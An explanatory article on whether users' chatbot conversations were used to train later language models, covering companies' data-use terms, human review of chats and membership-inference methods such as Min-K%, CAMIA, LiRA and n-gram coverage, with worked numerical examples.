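# Detecting after the fact whether chat logs were used to train a large language model

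## How conversations enter training, and what can be asked about them afterwards

Companies that run AI chatbots store users' conversations and train later models on some of them. Someone who has typed an unpublished proof, a medical history or a product plan into a chatbot may want to know, months later, whether a newer model was trained on it. They can't reliably find out by asking the newer model, because a language model has no access to a list of its training data.

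### What a model learns from a text

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At the start of training, the model's guesses are largely random. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually follow become more probable. After millions of sentences, the model gives most of the probability to plausible words such as "right", "around" and "back".

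The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss of a text is the average surprise over its n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 1, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.75. If the company then trains the model on this text and all four probabilities become 1/2, the loss falls to 1. Most tests for past training are based on this drop. But a cliché, or a passage that hundreds of websites quote, also has a low loss, even if the model was never trained on the copy in question.

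A language model's weights can hold enough information to rebuild some of its training texts, even though the model doesn't store them as sentences. OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of their training data and only adjust their weights. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Contextual Integrity for Language*, the privacy researcher Mireshghallah mentions a team that recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

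### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, and the stage decides which part of a conversation can leave a trace.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Mireshghallah puts the total for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 13 trillion tokens. A 2,000-token conversation seen once would make up roughly one part in 6.5 billion of that. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix, often heavy in mathematics, code and long documents. In both stages a conversation would count as ordinary text, so the model would learn to predict the user's words as well as the chatbot's.

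Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Developers commonly compute the loss on the answer alone, so the user's words serve as context and the model is not directly trained to predict them. In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. A real conversation may contribute only its opening prompt to this last step, leaving the reply the user originally received unused.

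If a mathematician pastes a draft into a chatbot and the company later trains on the conversation, how well the model learns the draft's wording may depend on how the conversation is used. The model might learn the wording well if the conversation goes into mid-training, but hardly at all if it becomes a prompt for reinforcement learning.

### The forms a conversation can take

In the simplest case, a conversation enters training word for word. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on the entire related conversation, along with any custom styles and preferences. It does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat.

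Companies usually remove identifiers from chats before training on them. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID, and its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI has built a small model, Privacy Filter, to mask personal information in training data (OpenAI, 2025). It looks for eight kinds of item: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On one standard benchmark, it caught 98% of the items it should have, and 94% of what it masked needed to be masked. OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and mask too little when a text offers little context.

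The before-and-after example that OpenAI published with the filter is a business email about a product launch. Masking removes the names, the launch date, the file number and the contact details, but a reader can still tell that there is a rollout in the second quarter, that it includes a launch and that its timeline has changed. None of the filter's eight categories covers ideas, so a proof strategy or a chemical recipe would pass through nearly intact. Most of the tokens survive, so the loss may still be informative to someone testing a model later, but the unusual strings a user would naturally search for, such as a name or a file number, are the most likely to have been removed.

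A conversation can also enter training through a reviewer's judgment of it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the related privacy hub, reviewers assess whether answers from its chatbot Gemini were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. The model may then learn to write the reviewer's answer in response to the user's prompt.

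Synthetic examples are further from the original conversation. A developer can have a model rewrite a conversation as new exercises, turning one user's question about a bug into fifty coding tasks with different variable names. OpenAI says it increasingly trains on synthetic data and generates some of it from "information and our models", but doesn't specify whether that information includes chats. If it does, a search for the user's sentences in the training data would find nothing.

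In the most indirect case, the developer uses only statistics about the conversations. For example, a company might notice that thousands of people ask about tax forms and get poor answers, and then buy or write more training material on tax. OpenAI describes this kind of use for data that business customers choose to share, which helps it identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform later training. The conversations then change the model, even though none of their text needs to be in its training data.

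### What the companies' terms allow

At the end of September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. Conversations from business accounts are not used by default. These defaults have important exceptions, and the terms have changed often enough that anyone who suspects a conversation was used for training needs to know its date.

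OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026) that it may train on content from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals unless the user opts out. The opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats. If a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, according to the help-centre version of the same document. OpenAI states in its help pages that it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI tells developers that the same has been true since 1 March 2023 for the API, the interface through which other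 companies' software calls its models.

Anthropic changed its terms in the autumn of 2025. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans had to choose by 28 September whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. Anthropic then moved the new policy's effective date to 8 October. The company keeps the data of users who allow training for five years, but excludes incognito chats from training and deleted conversations from future training. Conversations flagged for safety review can still be used to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user chose, and giving feedback again lets the company train on the whole conversation. The change does not apply to Claude for Work or Claude for Education.

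Under Google's terms of 5 May 2026, Google may train generative models on a user's Gemini chats if the Keep Activity setting is on. With it off, Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, which can include the last 24 hours of chats. The March 2025 terms said the activity setting was on by default for adults. Google keeps chats that a human reviewer has seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer linked to the account. The activity settings also don't control whether Google creates "anonymized data" from chats to improve its services, a phrase broad enough to cover statistics and perhaps more. Google doesn't train on Gemini data from employer-managed Workspace accounts by default, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*.

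These terms permit training on conversations but don't show which conversations were used. A user who never opted out knows that their conversation was eligible, but can't tell from the terms whether it was used to train a particular model, or in which of the forms above.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, gives a rare look at what happens to eligible conversations. Drawing on leaked internal documents and real prompts, it reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the replies. The work was partly meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. The contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but it concedes that sensitive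 details can get through.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that, even with the user's name removed, reviewers can see a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user above the prompt. The summary sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about human readers, but pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI's help text on consumer data lists improving model performance among the reasons for human access, unless the user has opted out, and says the company logs every access to user content. These logs could in principle show whether a person opened a given conversation, but not what a model learned from it.

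Like OpenAI, Anthropic has people review conversations, and it confirmed to 404 Media that it does so for users who have allowed training. A year earlier, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported that contract workers for Meta were reading people's conversations with its chatbots and could see real names.

Project Lily means that a stranger may have read the person's unpublished proof. But if the rating concerned the reply's flattering tone, training on it would have affected how the model flatters users, and a test for the proof might well find nothing.

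### WildChat

Company logs are closed to outsiders, so researchers need a substitute. In 2024 Wenting Zhao and colleagues released WildChat, a set of about one million real conversations with ChatGPT. Participants opted in to sharing their data in exchange for free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers can train a model on one part of such a set, hold back the rest, and check whether a test can distinguish the two parts.

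The set also shows some of what people put into chatbots. Mireshghallah and colleagues sorted conversations into eleven sensitive topics, including health, finance and company matters, job and visa applications, and personal relationships. They found a professor's draft recommendation letter with a student's marks, code with a working access token, and a student's letter with passport and visa numbers. In one conversation, a journalist pasted in a WhatsApp exchange with the mother of a disabled child and asked for an article. Software had replaced the phone numbers with placeholders, but the child's diagnosis remained in the text.

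Anyone can download WildChat, so evidence that a commercial model was trained on a WildChat conversation does not show that the developer used its own logs. The developer may have taken the conversation from the public set. In the journalist's case, a later model could also have learned much of the wording from a news site, because the published articles overlapped heavily with text from the conversations (an average of 0.62 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts).

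### Four different questions

People who ask whether a company "used" their conversation may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A text is a *member* if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. Membership inference is the attempt to tell which it is from the model's behaviour. Membership is clear for a conversation that entered the training data word for word, but less clear for one that a model rewrote first. If a model turned a conversation into fifty coding tasks, for example, the tasks are members but the conversation is not.

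*Influence* is the difference between the real model and the one the company would have got by leaving the conversation out. Almost any member has some influence, even if it changes the weights only very slightly, but people care about whether an answer changed. A conversation that enters training only as a statistic can have influence without being a member.

The question of *disclosure* is whether somebody can get the contents of a conversation out of the model. Mireshghallah defines a leak as information about the training data that one can infer from this model but not from other models trained on similar data. If a model is trained on clinical trial records, the fact that Alice has cancer would be a leak, but the fact that smoking can cause cancer would not, because any similar set of patients would teach it. A conversation can be a member of the training set for years without anyone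 extracting any of its text.

The remaining question is whether an *idea* passed from a conversation into a model without its wording. A proof strategy is like the fact about smoking in the clinical example, in that it is a general truth that a model might find without seeing the conversation. Unlike in that example, though, the reappearance of the general truth is itself the harm to the person who thought of it. Showing that the idea came from the conversation requires ruling out independent discovery, and there may be no matching sentence to use as evidence.

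A dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics brought the question to public attention. Writing at the time, the programmer Willison (2026) gives hypothetical cases in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that fall on different sides of these distinctions. In one, an API key, which works like a password, slips into a coding session, and a later model might reveal it to a stranger. This would be disclosure, and a single exact match would be strong evidence. In another, someone partly solves a famous problem with a chatbot's help, and that work might help a later model solve it first for somebody else. This would be influence through an idea, which is much harder to test.

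### Four levels of access

What a tester can do depends on how much of the model the tester can reach.

| Access | What the tester can do | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Send prompts, read replies, repeat many times | Any user |
| Token probabilities | Compute the loss of a chosen text, if the interface returns probabilities for it | Some API customers |
| Weights | Compute any loss exactly, inspect the model's internal state, train altered copies | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer |
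| Weights and training data | Search for the text, and retrain with and without it | The developer, or an auditor it admits |

If a model returns only text, a user can give it the first half of a conversation and see whether it produces the second half. Repeating the prompt many times gives a rough estimate of the probabilities, but the extra queries cost money. Interfaces that return probabilities often give them only for the few most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes only for text the model wrote, which isn't enough to compute the loss. Anyone can measure the loss exactly on open-weight models, whose weights are available to download. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't open-weight, so an outside auditor of their logs depends on the company's cooperation.

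A developer with full access to its training data can search for a conversation and find a verbatim copy, or a de-identified one with a little more work. But if the conversation was used to create a synthetic task, the developer won't find the link unless someone recorded where the task came from.

### Reading a test's error rates

Most membership tests give each text a score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a member. The tester chooses a threshold and calls any text that scores above it a member. Suppose a tester tries a method on ten texts whose status is already known. The five members score 10, 8, 6, 5 and 2, and the five non-members score 9, 4, 3, 1 and 0.

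With the threshold at 5, the test flags four of the five members, a true positive rate of 80%. It also flags the non-member with a score of 9, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the test then flags only one of the five members.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes the method's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. The five members and five non-members here form 25 pairs. The member with 10 scores above all five non-members, those with 8, 6 and 5 outscore four each, and the one with 2 outscores two. The member therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.0.

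Someone who wants to accuse a company over one conversation cares mainly about the test's false positive rate at the threshold in use, which an AUC of 0.76 doesn't give. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate such as 1%. Five non-members are too few to show that a test's false positive rate is that low. If a test flags none of 300 known non-members, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below about 1%, provided those 300 texts resemble the suspected conversation in everything except membership.

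## Scoring a single text for membership

A membership test compares a text's score with a threshold. Nearly all the scores in use rely on the fact that training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, and they differ mainly in what counts as an unusually low loss.

This line of work began in 2017, when Shokri and colleagues trained imitations of a target model on data they chose themselves, so they knew which examples were in each imitation's training data (members) and which were not (non-members). They then trained a second program to tell members from non-members by the imitations' outputs and applied it to the target, according to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021).

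### Plain loss

The simplest score is the loss itself: the tester calls the text a member if its loss is below a threshold.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out when such a test can succeed. In their experiment someone flips a coin and, depending on the result, draws an example either from the training data or from the wider population that the training data came from. The tester has to guess which. They measure success as the tester's advantage:

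advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

In the earlier ten-text example, a threshold of 5 gave rates of 80% and 20%, for an advantage of 0.6. Guessing gives an advantage of 0.

The advantage grows with overfitting, which is the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. If a model predicts new messages about as well as the ones it learned from, a loss threshold can barely tell them apart. Yeom and colleagues also proved a limit for models trained with differential privacy, which caps how much any one example can change the result. If the cap is ε, no membership test can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.1 that is about 0.11, but for any ε above 0.7 the formula exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible advantage, so it provides no useful limit.

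Suppose a user once typed "My sister Odile starts chemotherapy in Lyon on Monday." Count each word and the full stop as one token, and suppose a newer model assigns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| My | 1/16 | 4 |
| sister | 1/32 | 5 |
| Odile | 1/1024 | 10 |
| starts | 1/32 | 5 |
| chemotherapy | 1/64 | 6 |
| in | 1/4 | 2 |
| Lyon | 1/256 | 8 |
| on | 1/4 | 2 |
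| Monday | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The surprises add up to 45, so the loss is 4.5.

### The least likely tokens

Words such as "on" and "in" are easy to predict in almost any message, and they dilute the average. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that a non-member probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a member is less likely to. Their score, Min-K%, keeps only the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

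Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it), over the E least likely tokens

A score closer to zero is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one of Meta's LLaMA models, found that 20 worked best and used it in all their experiments.

The message above has ten tokens, so its Min-20% score is the average log probability of the two least likely tokens, "Odile" and "Lyon". Their log probabilities are −10 and −8, so the score is −9.

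A loss of 4.5 and a Min-20% score of −9 are not enough to tell whether the model was trained on the message about Odile. A message like "Thanks again for all your help, have a great weekend" might have a loss of 1.5 and a Min-20% score of −4 even if the company never trained on it, because the web is full of near-copies. A tester who set the loss threshold at 3 would call the thank-you note a member and the message about Odile a non-member, and could be wrong both times. The tester needs to know what loss the same model would have had on the same message without training on it. For the message about Odile, a loss of 4.5 without training would mean there is no sign of training, while a loss of 6 would mean something has made the message easier to predict. Measuring that loss requires retraining the model, so most of the other scores estimate it or use a substitute.

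### Estimating how hard a text is

Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, credit two early corrections to 2021 work on extracting training data by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors. One uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

zlib score = loss ÷ compressed size of the text

Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses to a small size, so the division keeps it from being misclassified as a member. However, zlib mostly exploits repeated strings, and the thank-you note has hardly any, so the correction has little effect on its score. The compressed size also grows with the length of the text, while the average loss does not, so the tester should only compare texts of similar length.

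The other correction brings in a second model:

reference score = loss under the target model − loss under the second model

If the second model has a loss of 4.6 on the message about Odile, the score is −0.1, which could easily be noise. If its loss is 6.0, the score is −1.5, and the target predicts the message far better than expected. Choosing the second model is difficult because its training data should ideally resemble the target's without containing the same texts, and outsiders rarely know what the target was trained on. Shi and colleagues used smaller models from the same family, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for the 65-billion one. Since the two share training data, the smaller one may have learned the text too.

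For a chat log, an obvious candidate is a model that the company released before the conversation, because its training data cannot include it. But the newer model may also be better at medical vocabulary or French place names, and the subtraction would make that improvement look like evidence of membership.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, do without a second target-sized model. They compare the text with slightly altered copies of itself, all scored by the target:

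neighbour score = loss of the text − average loss of its altered copies

They make the copies with BERT, a small model that fills in blanks. They leave the original word in place but randomly drop 70% of the numbers that represent it, so BERT tends to produce words with a similar meaning. If they blanked out the last word of "The movie was great" completely, BERT might well fill in "bad". They keep the 100 most suitable copies, each with one word replaced. For the message about Odile, one copy might have "begins" instead of "starts". If the model being tested has a much lower loss on the original than on its copies, they infer that it has learned that exact wording.

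This assumes that the copies would be about as probable as the original if neither had been in the training data, which is doubtful for the chatbot's half of any conversation. Shi and colleagues point out that the same calculation, called DetectGPT, is used to recognize machine-written text. A chatbot's replies are machine-written, and almost any change to them may raise the loss. Applying the neighbour score to a whole conversation could therefore produce a member-like result from the replies alone, so it is safer to test the user's own words.

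Min-K%++, by Zhang and colleagues, makes the comparison at each token, with the other tokens that could have stood in the same place. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula:

token score = (log p(token) − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the average log-probability over the model's whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by each token's probability, and σ is the standard deviation. The tester then averages the lowest k percent of token scores, as in Min-K%.

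For example, suppose a token has probability 1/4. In one sentence, the model gives 1/2 to a second token and 1/4 to a third. Then μ is −1.5 and σ is 0.5, so the token scores (−2 + 1.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. In another sentence, the remaining 3/4 is spread evenly over 96 other tokens, with 1/128 each. Then μ is −5.75 and σ is about 2.17, so the token scores about +1.7. It scores higher in the second sentence because it is a local peak there, 32 times as probable as any alternative. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), the method relies on the idea that training tends to leave the tokens of members near such peaks. *Gap-K%* proposes a further variant based on the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

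These refinements have not solved the problem. In a comparison in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the older scores mostly have AUCs between 0.5 and 0.6, except on computer code.

### Following the loss through a text

An average also hides where in the text the low losses occur. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post from Brave, the browser company where part of the Chang team works, uses the name "Harry Potter" as an example. A confident prediction of "Potter" after "Harry" is stronger evidence of membership when "Harry" is the first word of the text, because the prediction has to come from something the model learned in training. If the name has already appeared several times, any competent model will predict "Potter".

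Chang and colleagues built this idea into CAMIA, short for Context-Aware Membership Inference Attack, which they presented at a conference in 2025. It computes the loss at every token and derives several signals from the sequence:

- It divides the loss by the share of distinct tokens. A text in which half the tokens are repeats has its loss doubled, which removes the credit for easy repetition.
- It fits a straight line to the losses. They tend to fall faster along a member. In one pair of web texts, the loss fell by 0.016 per token in the member and 0.001 in the non-member.
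- It counts how many tokens have a low loss, because a single token can ruin an average. In one member, a switch from English to Bulgarian produced a loss of 484 at a single token.
- It measures how irregular the sequence is, since losses tend to jump around more in non-members.
- It places the text in the prompt and scores it a second time. The loss drops further for a non-member, which has more to gain from a copy to imitate.

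Members and non-members differed most over the first 100 tokens and hardly at all over the last 100. In a conversation, the user's opening prompt would therefore be the best part to test, provided the developer trained the model to predict the user's words.

To combine the signals, the tester needs a set of known non-members. For each signal, the tester finds the share of non-members with a value at least as member-like as the suspected text's. CAMIA adds up these shares and classifies the text as a member if the total is low. A tester who also has known members can instead train a simple classifier to weight the signals. A share of 0.2 means that one non-member in five looks at least as much like a member as the suspected text does on that signal. Chang and colleagues read it as 80% confidence that the text is a member, which overstates the evidence.

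CAMIA takes little compute once the tester has the token probabilities. Brave reports that scoring 1,000 scientific papers took about 38 minutes on one A100, a data-center chip. On such papers, CAMIA identified 32% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 20% for earlier methods.

### Comparing models trained with and without the text

A tester with enough computing power can measure directly how training on a text changes a model's score for it, by training some models with the text and others without it. Carlini and colleagues based the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) on this method.

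A low loss can be weak evidence that an example was in the training data. On one image classifier, the loss test was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its membership predictions should be most reliable. High loss was good evidence that an image was not in the training data, and the test was always right among the 1% with the highest losses. Low loss often just meant that the image was easy to classify.

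LiRA treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses: the text was in the training data, or it was out. Training involves chance, so under each hypothesis the developer could have ended up with many different models. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that for any given false positive rate the best possible test is to compute this ratio and compare it with a threshold:

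Λ = p(this model, if the text was in) ÷ p(this model, if the text was out)

Nobody can calculate the probability of an entire model with all its weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with a single number, its loss on the text in question, and estimate how that number varies under each hypothesis:

1. Draw many training sets from data like the target's, and put the text in half of them.
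2. Train a reference model on each set.
3. Compute each reference model's loss on the text. Fit one normal curve to the losses of the models that had the text, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. Compute the target's loss on the text, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Call the text a member if the ratio is above a threshold chosen for the false positive rate the tester will accept.

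For image classifiers they first rescale the model's confidence so that it follows a normal curve more closely.

The target has a loss of 4.5 on the message about Odile. If the reference models trained with the message average 4.6, those trained without it average 4.9, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2, the target is half a standard deviation from the "in" average and two from the "out" average. The ratio is e^((2² − 0.5²)/2), or about 6.5, so a loss of 4.5 is 6.5 times as likely if the message was in the training data. If the averages are 4.2 and 4.5 instead, the ratio is about 0.3, and the same loss is evidence against membership. The gap of 0.3 between the averages is invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. For a message that appeared once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, the two distributions could overlap almost completely.

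Offline LiRA uses only models trained without the text, so the tester can train them before knowing which texts to test. It takes less compute than the full version, which, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes, also needs models trained on the suspected text. The tester estimates how often a model trained without the text would have a loss as low as the target's. With the first set of numbers, this is about 2.3%. Under the rule in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), the tester declares membership if this figure is below the chosen false positive rate, so the message would count as a member at 5% but not at 1%.

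Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most of their experiments. Their small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, so training all 256 took about a day. The same reference models can be used to score many texts, as long as each text is in a random half of the models' training sets.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. They also tried RMIA, which can work with only one or two reference models, but found it less effective than LiRA in this setting.

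Applying the same procedure to the model behind a popular chatbot would require repeating its pre-training about 128 times. An outsider would also need similar data and the training recipe. The developer has both but has little reason to spend the money, since it can search its own training data for the conversation.

LiRA is more realistic for fine-tuning, because the reference models can all start from the same base model and repeat only the last, much shorter stage. An auditor with access from the developer could do this, and so could a developer that wants to know before release how much a model reveals about the conversations in its fine-tuning data. The ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data may also serve as a warning sign, and a developer can compute it without any reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* finds a strong relationship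 between this ratio and LiRA's success. The ratio is close to the overfitting gap that Yeom and colleagues identified.

### Testing with text output alone

All the scores so far need the model's probability for each token of a text the tester supplies, but a chatbot user gets only replies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only the model's replies.

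An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The tester gives the model the first half of the suspected text, asks it to continue, and repeats this many times. Hallinan and colleagues took 100 continuations per text for book excerpts and 50 for everything else. They then measured how much of the real second half each continuation reproduced:

coverage = share of tokens in the real second half that lie in a run of at least L tokens also found in the continuation

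Finally, they combined the values for all the continuations into one score, for instance by taking the highest. Results improved with more continuations and with a sampling temperature near 1, which means drawing words according to the model's own probabilities with little or no adjustment.

The first half of the message about Odile is "My sister Odile starts chemotherapy", and the second half is "in Lyon on Monday.", which is five tokens counting the full stop. Suppose one continuation is "in Paris on Monday." With L set to 3, the run "on Monday." covers three of the five tokens, so coverage is 0.6 even though the continuation missed "Lyon", the only token that was hard to guess. With 50 attempts at such a short message, some continuation will probably match well by luck, so the method needs longer texts with wording that nobody would guess.

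Duarte and colleagues devised DE-COP, another test that uses text output. The model has to pick the original passage from a list that also contains paraphrases. Hallinan and colleagues found that DE-COP did about as well as n-gram coverage on books with two of the three GPT-3.5 models, but was close to guessing on most other tests. DE-COP uses about 100 times the length of the text in tokens, while n-gram coverage with 50 continuations uses about 50 times. For a 2,000-token conversation, DE-COP would use roughly 200,000 tokens and coverage 100,000.

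Hallinan and colleagues concluded that newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, are more resistant to the test, but their evidence is mixed. On a set of Wikipedia texts that pairs old and new versions of the same article, coverage had an AUC of 0.55 for GPT-4o and between 0.58 and 0.64 for three GPT-3.5 models. On another set, which compares articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, the AUC was higher for GPT-4o, at 0.83, than for GPT-3.5, at between 0.65 and 0.68. The test can score well on the second set without detecting membership, because a model can write more accurately about older subjects without having trained on a particular article. The first set relies on the models having trained on the 2016 version of each article, but a newer model may have trained on a later one. The small gap between the models on the first set is therefore weak evidence of a trend towards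 better privacy.

GPT-4o dates from mid-2024, so we can't assume the result holds for the models now behind ChatGPT. In February 2026, Yin and colleagues ran a generalized version of the test on several models, but all were open-weight, so newer closed models remain untested by this method. On the paired Wikipedia articles, the test's AUC for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B was 0.54, about the same as for GPT-4o.

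Someone who tries this on their own conversation should use an account that has no access to that conversation. Many chatbots draw on saved memories or earlier chats, and if a chatbot quotes the conversation from those sources, that is not evidence that it was trained on the conversation. The prompts also give the company half of the private text again, so the person should send them in a temporary chat or use another setting that excludes them from training.

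### Training the model to reconstruct the text

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, suspect that a model's weights hold more traces of its training data than appear in its ordinary output. They try to bring these out by training the model further.

The tester takes a copy of the model and, as in n-gram coverage, has it continue the first half of each suspected text. The tester then trains the copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding continuations that resemble the real second half. After several rounds, the tester samples new continuations and scores them. Yin and colleagues expect members to become easier to reconstruct than non-members, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what is already in the weights and adds little new information.

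The training itself could teach the model the answers. To limit this, the method, called ADRA, mixes the real second half with distractors, which are the second halves of other suspected texts. A continuation earns a reward equal to its similarity to whichever second half it matches best, so the reward doesn't reveal which one is real.

A second version, ADRA+, starts with an estimate p, between 0 and 1, that the text is a member. The estimate comes from an ordinary score such as Min-K%++:

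reward = p × (best match including the real ending) + (1 − p) × (best match among distractors only)

If a continuation has a similarity of 0.3 to the real ending and 0.2 to the best distractor, it scores 0.29 when p is 0.9 and 0.21 when p is 0.1. The score therefore favours real endings more strongly for texts that already looked like members. This may reinforce the first guess about membership, whether it was right or wrong.

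On the paired Wikipedia articles, ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.61 with Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.54 for repeated sampling and 0.51 for Min-K%++. Across all tests on six open-weight models, the two versions improved on the next-best method by an average of 10.7%. The method needs access to the model's weights and enough computing power to train it further, so it is suited to auditors and researchers.

### Activations and gradients

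A tester with the weights can also look at what happens inside the model as it processes a text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) compute statistics at every layer: how concentrated the predictions are, how the model spreads its weight over earlier tokens, and how much the activations change from one layer to the next. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, this gives 2,085 numbers per text. They train a classifier on these numbers for known members and non-members, then apply it to new texts.

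The memTrace method had an AUC of 0.89 on Wikipedia text with that model, while plain loss had an AUC of 0.50. The middle layers were the most informative. A classifier with this many inputs can also pick up differences between members and non-members that have nothing to do with training, so the result depends heavily on how well the two groups match. When software replaced about 15% of the words in the Wikipedia members, the classifier classified only 15% of the altered texts as members, so a developer that rewrites conversations before training on them might defeat it.

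Other methods use gradients. The gradient of the loss shows, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. G-Drift, from Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, takes one step the other way, as if to unlearn the text:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss

Here η is a small number such as 0.01. Before and after the step, the tester records the loss, the raw score of the correct token and one measure of the final activations. The tester also records how far the activations moved. These seven numbers go into a simple classifier, which again needs labeled examples of members and non-members.

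Ranjan and colleagues are inconsistent about how membership affects these numbers. Their abstract says that members move less than non-members, but their introduction says that members move more strongly. The classifier can learn the direction from its examples, but the explanation remains unsettled. Their test also favored their method, because they fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorize them, and some of the non-members were questions paired with a wrong answer. A model that had the right answer would treat those differently, whether or not the true version was in the fine-tuning data. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* also proposes a detector based on gradients.

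### What each method needs

Someone with an ordinary chatbot account can run only the methods that work on text output.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the tester needs | Can a chatbot user run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, zlib, Min-K% | Probability of each token in the text | Texts of known status, to set a threshold | No |
| Second model | Probability of each token | A comparable model without the text | No |
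| Neighbours | Probability of each token | About 100 altered copies | No |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token | Texts of known status | No |
| CAMIA | Probability of each token | Known non-members, preferably members too | No |
| LiRA | Probability of each token | About 128 reference models and data like the target's | No |
| N-gram coverage | Text output | 50 to 100 continuations per text; texts of known status | Yes |
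| DE-COP | Text output | Paraphrases from another model | Yes |
| ADRA, ADRA+ | Weights, with further training | A pool of suspected texts | No |
| memTrace | Weights | Known members and non-members | No |
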